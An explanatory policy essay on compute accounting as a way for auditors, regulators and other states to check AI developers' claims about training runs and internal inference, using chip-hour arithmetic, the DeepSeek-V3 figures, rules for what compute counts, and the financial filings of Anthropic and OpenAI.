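# Compute accounting as a check on claims about internal AI use

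## What compute accounting is and which claims it could check

Compute accounting is a way of checking what AI companies and governments say about their use of computing power, or "compute". The largest AI systems run on specialised chips that are expensive, draw a lot of electricity and mostly sit in large data centres. The verifier may be an auditor, a regulator, an outside researcher or another state. If it knows roughly how many chips an organisation has and how long it ran them, it can estimate the compute used and compare that with the work the organisation reports. Some forms of the check need only the billing records that cloud companies already keep, but the strictest need measuring devices, most of which nobody has yet built or tested.

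In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a risk report describing two models it had not released. The company called the stronger one Model 2 and had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), noted that the report covered events only up to 15 July, and that the trust that could request an outside review had not done so. He thought better of Anthropic for disclosing so much, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

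Suppose a developer in that position also said that it had no model trained with more compute than the ones it had disclosed. OpenAI made a similar claim in a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), writing that it did not "currently possess any models" at the level its own safety framework calls Critical. What evidence could an outsider use to check such a statement?

Testing the developer's public products would not settle a claim about internal AI use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that such tests miss whatever the developer keeps to itself. Employees sometimes talk, and Mills drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), but their accounts are not a complete record of internal use. Published documentation is also thin. For *From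 Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 model creators and could directly verify only 21% of them from the material released alongside. Those claims concerned performance, safety and reliability, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how a claim about compute would fare. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes outside visibility into internal use as limited.

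A hidden model does need chips to train it, however, and chips are hard to hide in large numbers.

### Chips, operations and hours

An AI chip is a processor designed to do the enormous number of multiplications and additions in a neural network. Analysts usually use Nvidia's H100 as the standard and convert other chips into H100-equivalents. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion of them a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real computations reach only a share of that peak, called their utilisation. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip in use for one hour.

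A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s, at an assumed utilisation of 40%, would take about 70 million chip-hours, or some 33,000 chips running for ninety days. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts an H100's power draw at about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At that rate, the run would need a little over 50 megawatts around the clock, as much as 40,000 American homes use. Parshall considers facilities above about 10 megawatts readily detectable by satellite.

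Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. It is internal when the developer or agency does it for its own purposes and not for customers, such as when AI agents write the company's code or analyse documents for a ministry. A large training run usually occupies one big block of closely linked chips for months. Inference needs much less communication between chips, so an operator can spread it over many sites.

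Baker and colleagues compare the resources that go into AI by how specialised each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. High-end chips do fairly well on both, which is one reason to count them rather than something else. Electricity has a large footprint but countless other uses, and some data centres use hardly any water. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space and are easy to copy, so a verifier who tried to account for every copy of an algorithm would have to search laptops. Accounting for chips mostly leaves small users alone. Chips also leave a commercial trail of purchases, rental contracts and power connections, and the trail starts in very few places. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts the share of the most advanced AI chips made by one company, TSMC, at about 90%.

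This makes small-scale use harder to check. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so a verifier who wanted to track tens of AI chips would also have to watch for people pooling gaming computers.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Compute accounting could therefore support the claim that a developer did not train a larger model on its own chips, but it could not show that the developer doesn't have one, since it might have stolen the weights or been given them.

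### Two meanings of the term

In its older sense, compute accounting is close to bookkeeping. Jackson and colleagues, writing in 2022 for CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, complained that there was no generally accepted standard for recording how much compute a project used. In finance, they pointed out, common accounting principles let a company consolidate its dealings with several banks and let investors compare firms. They wanted common standards for compute too, partly so that companies could manage their budgets and partly so that governments could oversee the technology.

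Later writers narrowed this to how much compute a customer used, a question its cloud company could answer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a version for enforcing limits on what cloud companies may supply to restricted customers. The provider calculates each job's FLOP from the number of chips, their speed, the time and the utilisation, adds up the jobs for each customer, and checks the sum against the chip-hours it billed. Even when nobody knows what the customer was doing, the total sets an upper limit on the size of any run it carried out with that provider, so a customer that used 10^24 FLOP in a quarter did not carry out a run of 10^25 FLOP there in that quarter.

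Baker and colleagues use the term differently, and say so in a footnote. For them an estimate of total use is only half of the job. The verifier also adds up the uses that the operator has declared, and asks whether they explain the total. Written as a balance:

available compute = declared uses + idle + unaccounted

In an invented example, a developer has 100,000 H100s for a ninety-day quarter, or 216 million chip-hours. It declares 80 million for training and experiments, 90 million for serving customers and 20 million for internal inference, and it logs 16 million as idle. The remaining 10 million, a little under 5%, are unexplained. At 40% utilisation, they amount to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough for an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP but not for one of 10^26.

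The sum always balances because "unaccounted" is defined as whatever is left, so its value as evidence depends entirely on where the other figures come from. If the developer supplies all of them, it can make the remainder zero. The verifier needs an independent figure for the left-hand side, and getting one is not trivial even when the company is honest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates the compute that five leading developers use, warns that this differs from what they own, because some of them rent most of it. Idle time also needs evidence, because a developer could report a hidden run as idle time. A remainder of 5% does not prove that anything was hidden, since failed jobs, sloppy logs or a slightly wrong chip count could also produce one.

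### Correct declarations and complete ones

The balance can mislead in two quite different ways: a declared use may be false, or the total may leave out chips that the verifier does not know about. Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with the same pair of problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency asks whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Baker and colleagues started from that distinction and divided it further, into four subgoals:

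- 1A: the declared uses took place as described, so that the model really came from the run the developer names.
- 1B: the declared uses comply with whatever rule is in force, for example a limit on dangerous capabilities.
- 2A: the known data centres did no large-scale work beyond what their operators declared.
- 2B: no large data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, exist outside the declarations.

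Subgoals 2A and 2B concern undeclared use. Compute accounting in the sense of the balance is a method for 2A, since it is used to check what the chips in a known data centre did. It can't be applied to a data centre that nobody has found, so 2B requires other evidence, such as chip sales or electricity demand. It also depends on 1A, because a developer that reports a 60-million-hour training run as an 80-million-hour one can hide 20 million hours of other use.

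Baker and colleagues argue that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, since a developer with something to hide will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. They allow one exception, in which a developer combines routes by using some unexplained hours in a known data centre and some chips in an unknown one. It therefore matters which subgoals a proposal leaves out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, describes a device that records a fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work matches. The paper sets aside both 1B and 2B. Even if the device worked perfectly, it would not detect work done in a second data centre.

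The terminology is not quite settled. Parshall uses "completeness" to mean that every relevant chip has been declared, and treats an undeclared job on a declared chip as a failure of correctness. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the same job falls under 2A and makes the declaration incomplete. Both draw on arms control, and the difference matters mainly to readers moving between the two.

Shavit likes the comparison with nuclear inspections because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, much as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and inspectors still built a working system around them. But an inspector who doubts the records can weigh the uranium again. A verifier who recounts the chips a year later can establish what they did only if someone kept a record at the time that the operator could not alter afterwards. Shavit proposes to address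 this by having each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory for inspectors to examine later.

### Four kinds of claim

A developer might make several kinds of claims about work that outsiders cannot see, such as that it has no larger model, how large a particular training run was, how much inference it runs internally, and what that inference is for. Compute records provide much better evidence about some of these claims than others.

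Claims about the size of a run are the easiest to check. The developer has named a model and a figure, so the verifier mostly needs 1A, and even a crude estimate of the chips available to the developer sets an upper limit on the run's size. If the developer has understated the run, the missing hours appear as unaccounted compute.

A claim that no further runs took place is harder to check, because there is nothing to examine. Shavit's approach is to prove that a forbidden run did not happen partly by proving which runs did. That requires the whole balance, with 1A, 2A and 2B all in reasonable order, and even then it only rules out runs above a certain size. In the invented example above, the verifier could say that the known chips had no room for a further run much above 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Compute accounting cannot show that there was no other model, but it may be able to show that there was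 none above that size, on those chips, in that quarter.

Developers probably have good figures for their own internal inference. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes measuring, among other things, how a company divides its compute among stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. According to the paper, companies are likely to track compute closely for cost reasons, and the main difficulty is sorting uses into categories. The paper proposes this measure because a rise in internal inference, especially relative to customers' use, could mean that AI is doing more of the company's research, whereas growth in both together may only mean that the company is growing. Outsiders have more difficulty getting the split between internal and customer use, because the same model can serve both on the same chips. A verifier therefore needs another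 source, such as sales figures or an audited disclosure. The line between training and inference has also blurred, since developers use models to generate training data, which is inference done for the purpose of training.

Compute accounting is least useful for checking claims about purpose. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. This is at least as true of inference. A bill can look the same whether a million chip-hours went to testing software or to preparing a cyberattack. To tell the two apart, a verifier would have to examine the code and data or talk to the people involved. A compute record can at most show that a stated purpose is implausible, as when an agency declares a small translation service but runs 20,000 chips day and night.

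People worried about concentrated power most want to check these last two claims, the amount and the purpose of internal inference. A leader who wants to do something improper has usually needed many others to help, and some of them refuse or talk. The whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues propose rely on this, because large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. If AI systems take over much of the work, fewer people need to know about it. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without restraint could itself centralise information and power, so simply letting a government read everything would not solve the problem.

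Anthropic has told the public that Model 2 exists and will stay inside the company, but outsiders would still want to know how many copies are running and on whose instructions.

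## The arithmetic: matching declared work to chip-hours

Developers usually describe a training run by the model's size and the amount of training text, while data centres record chip-hours. To compare the two, a verifier has to convert between them. The formulas are short and work well with honest inputs. Most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation, which is also the term a developer could most easily use to hide something.

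### From a model's size to chip-hours

A language model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model first runs forwards to predict what comes next. This takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

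training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A study written for the EU's Joint Research Centre recommends this formula for most cases. It leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others around it. That computation grows with the length of the text, but omitting it usually makes little difference. In the study's comparison for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

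A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so the formula should include only these active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Using the larger number in the formula would overstate its training compute 18-fold.

The next step is to divide by what one chip does in an hour:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

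At its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour. The same relation can be used to calculate training compute from the number of chips and the time they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate compute either from chip use or from a count of training operations when checking whether a model passes the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission asks for an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

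In practice the two methods do not agree that closely. The Joint Research Centre study compared them on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It suggests asking developers for both figures, because a developer that under-reported would then have to falsify two sets of inputs consistently.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

DeepSeek published all the figures needed for this calculation. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and reported using 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit speed.

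- Work done: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Work the chips could have done at peak: 2.788 million × 3.56 × 10^18 ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Implied utilisation: 3.3 ÷ 9.9, or about 33%.

A third of peak speed is within the usual range for training language models, which the Joint Research Centre study gives as 20% to 60%. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, according to InfoQ (2025). Combined with the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP above, that implies about 35% of peak speed. Two companies on different continents therefore report nearly the same amount of work per chip-hour on very similar chips.

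*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from DeepSeek, allows a closer check because it reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which leaves about 120,000 of the reported chip-hours for the later stages of training. The paper also gives a figure of about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula. These figures give a utilisation of 39%, and the paper reports 38.94%.

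The numbers are consistent with each other, but they all come from DeepSeek, and a company could also invent consistent numbers. V3's weights are public, so outsiders can count its parameters, but they can't determine the number of training tokens from the weights.

A wide range of claims would also pass this check. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the chip's peak is about twice as high, so the minimum possible for this run is a little under half a million hours. But any utilisation between 20% and 60% of the 16-bit peak would have looked normal, and at those rates the run would have taken between 1.5 and 4.6 million hours. If DeepSeek had used 4 million hours and reported 2.8 million, the arithmetic would not have revealed the discrepancy. To allow for this, the Joint Research Centre study would treat the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance only if they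 were more than ten times apart.

At $2 an hour, 2.788 million chip-hours cost about $5.6 million, and many people took this as the price of developing DeepSeek's model. Sceptics replied that the company must have spent far more and probably had many more than 2,048 chips. Most of the public argument was about these two points, and the calculation for the final run can't settle either. DeepSeek had left earlier research and experiments out of the figure. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* mentions some of these experiments, in which engineers tried 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it in the final run. That run kept the 2,048 chips busy for only 57 days, so the same chips could have carried out five more like it in a full year. A verifier who accepted every number in the example would still not know what the chips did for the rest of the year, or whether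 the company had others.

### Why utilisation is the weak term

Once the verifier has confirmed them, the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the chip's peak speed are fixed. Utilisation depends on the job, the network between the chips and the skill of the engineers. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%. In training, chips spend time waiting for data from memory, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished.

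Inference can be far less efficient. When a model generates text one token at a time, the chip does little arithmetic with each number it fetches from memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that memory speed then limits how fast the model can run, leaving most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Operators can use more of that capacity by handling many requests at once, but they may choose not to if they want quick replies.

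This matters a good deal for claims about internal inference. Running a model forwards takes two operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 74 billion operations for each token. Suppose a developer used 20 million H100-hours for internal inference, as in the invented example earlier. At 1% utilisation, that would produce roughly 10 trillion tokens, and at 10% nearly 100 trillion. Someone who knew only the chip-hours would be uncertain by a factor of ten about how much work the company's AI systems had done. If the company disclosed only its tokens, the chip-hours would be just as uncertain.

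People also calculate utilisation in different ways. For the same DeepSeek-V3 run, it is 33% with the simple formula, 39% with attention included, and 44% under a convention that counts comparisons between all pairs of tokens. The model needs only half of those comparisons, those between each token and the tokens before it. Measured against the chips' peak 8-bit speed, the 33% would fall to about 17%. A verifier who combined the 44% with the simple formula would conclude that the run needed only 2.1 million chip-hours, and about a quarter of DeepSeek's reported hours would seem unaccounted for.

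Recomputation causes a similar confusion. In training, the forward step produces intermediate results that the backward step needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. "Model FLOP" counts only the unique operations, while "hardware FLOP" also includes the repeats. If a developer repeats the whole forward step, its chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, a third more work for the same model. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) uses the first count, and hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) uses the second. The simple formula gives model FLOP, so the matching rate is MFU.

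### Three ways to do the accounts

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to decide how much of a data centre's activity the declared jobs explain. All three assume that the verifier has already confirmed the number of operations in each declared job, for example by examining the code or re-running parts of it. Where a value is uncertain, the verifier picks the one that leaves a dishonest operator the least room to hide undeclared work, which inevitably makes the check harder for honest operators to pass.

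**Assume that the operator ran its jobs efficiently.** The verifier counts the hours in which chips were active, perhaps with electricity meters on the servers, and then calculates how many hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

A cautious verifier assumes a high peak speed and a high MFU, so the declared work explains fewer chip-hours. An honest operator with mediocre software would then fail the check. Baker and colleagues write that training runs commonly reach an MFU of around 50%. At that rate, the simple formula would have explained 1.85 million of DeepSeek-V3's 2.79 million hours, and the remaining third would have looked like hidden work.

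Assuming low utilization has the opposite effect. At 25%, the calculation would have allowed DeepSeek 3.7 million chip-hours, 900,000 more than it reported using, and it could have used the extra hours for anything.

Baker and colleagues would base the assumed rate on what similar jobs have achieved on similar chips, or on theoretical models of the hardware. They also suggest helping operators reach that rate, possibly with compensation, though they concede this would mean transferring technology to a rival. The verifier may even need to check the peak speed, because a chipmaker in the same country could collude with the operator. A verifier who distrusted the data sheet could take a chip apart and scan its layers.

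**Estimate the operations from physical measurements.** Here the verifier doesn't need to know how fast the chips should have been. It measures the power they drew over time and multiplies the energy by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy. It then compares this total with the operations that the declared jobs explain:

hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

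The ratio at the end allows for recomputation. A cautious verifier sets it low, and the strictest value, 1, allows for none. At that ratio, an honest developer that recomputed the whole forward step would perform eight operations for every six it could explain, so a quarter of its work would look undeclared. The verifier could instead require operators to stay below an agreed ratio, but Baker and colleagues expect a ban on recomputation to make training substantially less efficient. Inference normally involves no recomputation, so the method suits it better.

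However, the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy is hard to pin down because it depends on numerical precision, memory traffic, clock speed and cooling. Meta noticed that its throughput while training Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day. A verifier might therefore be able to narrow a server's activity only to a few possibilities, such as a certain number of training operations or a different number of inference operations.

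Baker and colleagues show how an operator could exploit this. An operator might have two servers. With the energy it used, the first could have done 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second could have done 200 of job A or 100 of job B. The operator runs each server on the job it does best and gets 400 operations, then claims to have assigned the jobs the other way round and declares only 200. This hides half of the work, and the declaration is still consistent with every meter reading. They propose accepting only declarations that allocate jobs to servers reasonably efficiently.

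When checking training runs, a verifier cannot combine the strict versions of this method and the efficiency assumption. Developers often recompute results because fetching them from memory would take longer. If they stopped recomputing to satisfy the operation count, their runs could slow down, and the efficiency assumption would then leave more of their chip-hours unexplained.

**Match the physical signature of each job.** A job leaves a pattern over time in the power that chips draw and in the data moving in and out of them. The verifier works out the pattern that a declared job ought to produce and counts the hours that show it:

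chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the expected signature

Comparing the operator's chip-hours with results from the verifier's reference machines avoids the need to estimate utilisation. A cautious verifier would treat every unmatched hour as unexplained, but this would count against an honest operator whose equipment behaved differently from the reference machines, perhaps because of faults or different cooling. The comparison could also err in the operator's favour. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that an operator could squeeze a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, and they think researchers should test this.

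Signatures can also support the efficiency assumption. If an operator finds a way to run faster than the verifier assumed, the new software may produce an unexpected pattern, which would show that something has changed.

The final step in all three methods is to argue that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this step "non-trivial" for most ways of classifying chip activity. The DeepSeek figures suggest why, since a wrong guess about utilisation could by itself leave half as many chip-hours unexplained as explained.

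### What should count

The dispute over DeepSeek's $5.6 million was partly about what the total should include. A developer runs many experiments before a large training run and abandons some versions of the model. It may also use other models to write training data or grade answers.

The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, takes a fairly narrow view of which compute to count. Its *Issue Brief* recommends leaving out recomputed operations because they save memory without improving the model. It also recommends leaving out discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them.

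Casper, Bailey and Schreier's *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) opposes both exclusions. Its first principle is to count all the compute and money a project used, including experiments, discarded branches, synthetic data and teacher models. The only exemptions are open resources that already existed and activities undertaken solely to reduce risks to society. Under its principles, developers may use reasonable estimates but should itemise them. The paper treats DeepSeek-V3 as an example of counting too narrowly.

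The Commission and the Joint Research Centre study fall between these positions, and they disagree with each other on some points.

| | European Commission | Joint Research Centre study | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Developers may leave them out | Leave out | Count |
| Synthetic data that is not public | Count, including rejected samples | Count only if it depends on the current state of the model in training | Count |
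| Training a teacher model | Developers may leave it out | Leave out, but count the teacher's inference | Count, unless the teacher was already open |
| Safety work | Developers may leave out evaluations and red-teaming | No exemption for safety training | Leave out if it serves only to reduce risks to society |

The exemption for safety work is probably the most contentious. Casper and colleagues do not want a compute limit to discourage developers from making models safer. But the Joint Research Centre study argues that safety training can also make a model more capable, and that it is often hard to tell the two apart. The exemption would also make hidden work harder to find, because a developer could label almost anything as safety work.

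Synthetic data and reinforcement learning can change the total considerably. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, which is inference, and training then strengthens whatever led to good results. The Joint Research Centre study gives the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go entirely through games against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

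Language models show the same effect on a smaller scale. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the Commission wants all 100 to count. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on one takes six. If the samples are equally long and come from a model the same size as the one being trained, generating all 100 takes over three times as much compute as training on the 10. Work after initial training used to take a small share of the compute. The Joint Research Centre study estimates that the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as its initial training. For DeepSeek-R1, a later model trained to reason at length, the study estimates that work after initial training took about 20% of the total.

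Most of these rules serve a different purpose from comparing declared compute with available compute. A regulator with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP wants to know how capable a model might be, so it makes some sense to ignore failed experiments. A verifier looking for hidden runs has to explain every chip-hour, including the wasted ones. If a developer reported its training compute exactly as the Commission asks, its declaration would omit experiments, evaluations and recomputation, and the verifier would find a large unexplained remainder even though the company had followed the rules.

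Adding up totals for individual models can also count some work twice. Under the broad rule that Casper and colleagues propose, the totals for two models with the same teacher would each include the compute used to train that teacher, although the chips did that work only once. Casper and colleagues also ask for itemised reports, which would let a verifier count each block of chip-hours once and let a regulator pick out the items that its own definition covers. The reports would also have to state the numerical precision of each job, because the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, but a chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations in an hour.

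## What developers report, and what their financial accounts add

A verifier needs figures for this arithmetic, and developers mostly choose which ones to publish. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released unusually detailed numbers about their own use of AI. The numbers that drew the most attention are two percentages and a median, with no totals. Anthropic's stock-market filing includes a total, but it is in dollars.

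### Percentages and a median

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies track how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their compute. It also included some of Anthropic's own figures. For 13–20 July, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute and AI-led research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

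Both figures are shares of research compute, so they leave out the compute that serves customers. They also cover little more than a week. A share can change even when the amount of AI-led research does not. Suppose AI-led research takes 12 of every 100 chip-hours, and the company then starts a training run that adds 50 more. The share falls to 8%, although the AI systems are doing as much research as before. To use the 12% as a measure of internal inference, a verifier would also need to know whether it includes the experiments that AI agents launch or only the computing that runs the agents.

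OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, uses a different measure and reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Multiplying this figure by the number of researchers would probably give a total that is much too low, because a median is the middle value and does not depend on how much the heaviest users consume. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top researchers used up to $23,000 a day. If a team of five used $500, $1,000, $2,400, $6,000 and $23,000 a day, multiplying the median by five would give $12,000, but the actual total would be $32,900.

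Even a correct total for researchers would omit other staff and any AI systems that run without a particular person in charge. It would also go out of date quickly. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Epoch AI's Luke Emberson found that the researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about once a month. If that pace continued, use in December would be four times as high as in October. Emberson valued this use at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, which include any profit OpenAI makes on a sale, so $2,400 is not what the computing cost the company.

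As a rough indication of scale, a hypothetical 1,000 researchers at $2,400 a day each would come to about $0.9 billion a year, or $2.4 billion if use were as uneven as in the team of five. Epoch AI cites testimony by Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026. On these assumptions, the researchers' agents would account for 2–5% of the company's compute spending, so their use could double without changing the total much.

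### The stock-market filing

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it has to file a registration statement describing its business and finances. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, includes a line for "compute and infrastructure". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported that this expense was $8.945 billion in the six months to 30 June, compared with revenue of $16.286 billion.

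The company also divided the bill by use. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), most of it went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. Research and development therefore took at least $4.5 billion in half a year. Outsiders had previously relied on leaks for this sort of breakdown. Epoch AI, for example, took its figure of $4.1 billion for training in 2025 from The Information, a technology news site.

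Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had amended its filing to add results for July to September, when revenue reached $17 billion and the company made an operating loss. The investment research firm Sacra puts compute and infrastructure expense for that quarter at $9.863 billion, more than in the previous six months combined. That brought the nine-month total to $18.808 billion, compared with $4.381 billion a year earlier.

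Outsiders can use the filing to convert the September percentages into crude dollar estimates, which they could not do from the percentages alone. If half of the compute bill went to research, the least that "most" allows, 12% of the research share comes to about $21 million a week at the first-half rate of spending, or about $45 million at the third-quarter rate. Neither calculation is quite right, because the July snapshot falls in the third quarter but the published split covers the first half. At $2 per chip-hour, these sums would pay for roughly 60,000 to 130,000 H100s running all week.

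The research category can include final training runs, experiments, failed runs and internal inference. A company could shift billions of dollars from one of these to another without changing the research total. The earlier evidence about OpenAI suggests that final training runs are a fairly small part of research spending. Longterm Wiki summarises an estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $2 billion on inference. Most of the research compute probably went to experiments or to models that OpenAI did not release.

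### What the bill can test

Suppose Anthropic claimed that it had carried out no training run larger than 10^27 FLOP in the first half of 2026. (This is an invented claim.) A verifier who had only the filing could work as follows:

- At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $8.945 billion pays for about 4.5 billion H100-hours.
- At 40% utilisation, those hours amount to 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP.
- If a third of them served customers, the rest amount to about 4.2 × 10^27.

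The money could therefore have paid for the forbidden run several times over, so the filing isn't enough to confirm the claim. It does set an upper limit on how much compute the company could have bought. A run of 10^28 FLOP would have needed about 7 billion chip-hours, or $14 billion, so if Anthropic had claimed one, a reader could have told from the accounts that the claim was false. The same check would catch a company that declared more compute for internal inference, training and serving customers than its spending could have bought.

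However, the limit depends heavily on the price per chip-hour. At $1 it doubles to nearly 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, and at $4 it halves. Prices vary that much partly because long contracts are cheaper than short ones. According to Sacra, Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. If that compute cost twice as much per hour as the rest, Anthropic got 25% fewer chip-hours for its money that quarter than it would have at the lower price. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares this growth with 3x at OpenAI. Both rates measure spending, so the amount of computing could have grown faster or slower.

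Converting dollars into hours has other problems. Anthropic buys several kinds of chips, including Google's TPUs, so an H100-hour is only a notional unit for it. "Infrastructure" may include networks, storage and ordinary processors that do little of the arithmetic. A company that owns its chips spreads their purchase price over several years, and once it has written them off, it can keep running them for little more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. The contracts in the filing, which Downing puts at $800 billion, are commitments to pay for future capacity, so they don't show how much the company has used. Converting chip-hours to FLOP then adds the uncertainty about utilisation and numerical precision.

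If a developer discloses both its spending and its capacity, a verifier can check one against the other. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity for 2025, which Epoch AI converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's capacity had been roughly tripling each year. If it grew steadily during 2025, it averaged about a million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 billion chip-hours. Brockman described the $50 billion for 2026 as triple the previous year's spending, so OpenAI spent nearly $17 billion in 2025, or about $1.85 per chip-hour.

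That is close to the $2 per chip-hour used to estimate the cost of DeepSeek-V3, so the two disclosures are consistent. But if OpenAI had secretly used twice as many chips for the same money, the price would have been a little over 90 cents. That would be cheap but perhaps not impossible, because newer chips do more work per dollar. This check might expose an error of a factor of three or four, but it would miss one of 20%. Both figures also came from OpenAI, so neither independently confirms the other.

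A supplier's accounts are more independent than the developer's own. SpaceX disclosed in its stock-market filing that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two data-centre clusters, with a discount at first (reported by Quartz, 2026). The full rate is $3.75 billion a quarter, or 38% of Anthropic's third-quarter bill. If Anthropic had reported a quarterly total of $3 billion, a reader could have found the contradiction without access to either company.

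### Why a filing carries more weight than a blog post

The main reason is that errors in a filing can be expensive. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company over a materially false registration statement without proving intent to deceive. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they took reasonable care to check the statement. A deliberate falsehood can be a crime. A misleading percentage in a blog post may also carry legal risks, but usually less direct ones.

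An independent auditor must also examine the annual accounts. The audit tests whether the company incurred the expenses it reports and recorded them in the right place. It does not normally examine what the chips computed, so audited accounts could correctly record an undeclared training run as research spending. American rules also allow a company to include unaudited figures for part of a year, so a half-year split may not have been audited, and the share that served customers is an estimate in any case.

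The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator that receives these filings, does not vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 10 November, says so and adds that the prospectus is incomplete and may change. The liability to buyers applies to the version in force when the company sells its shares.

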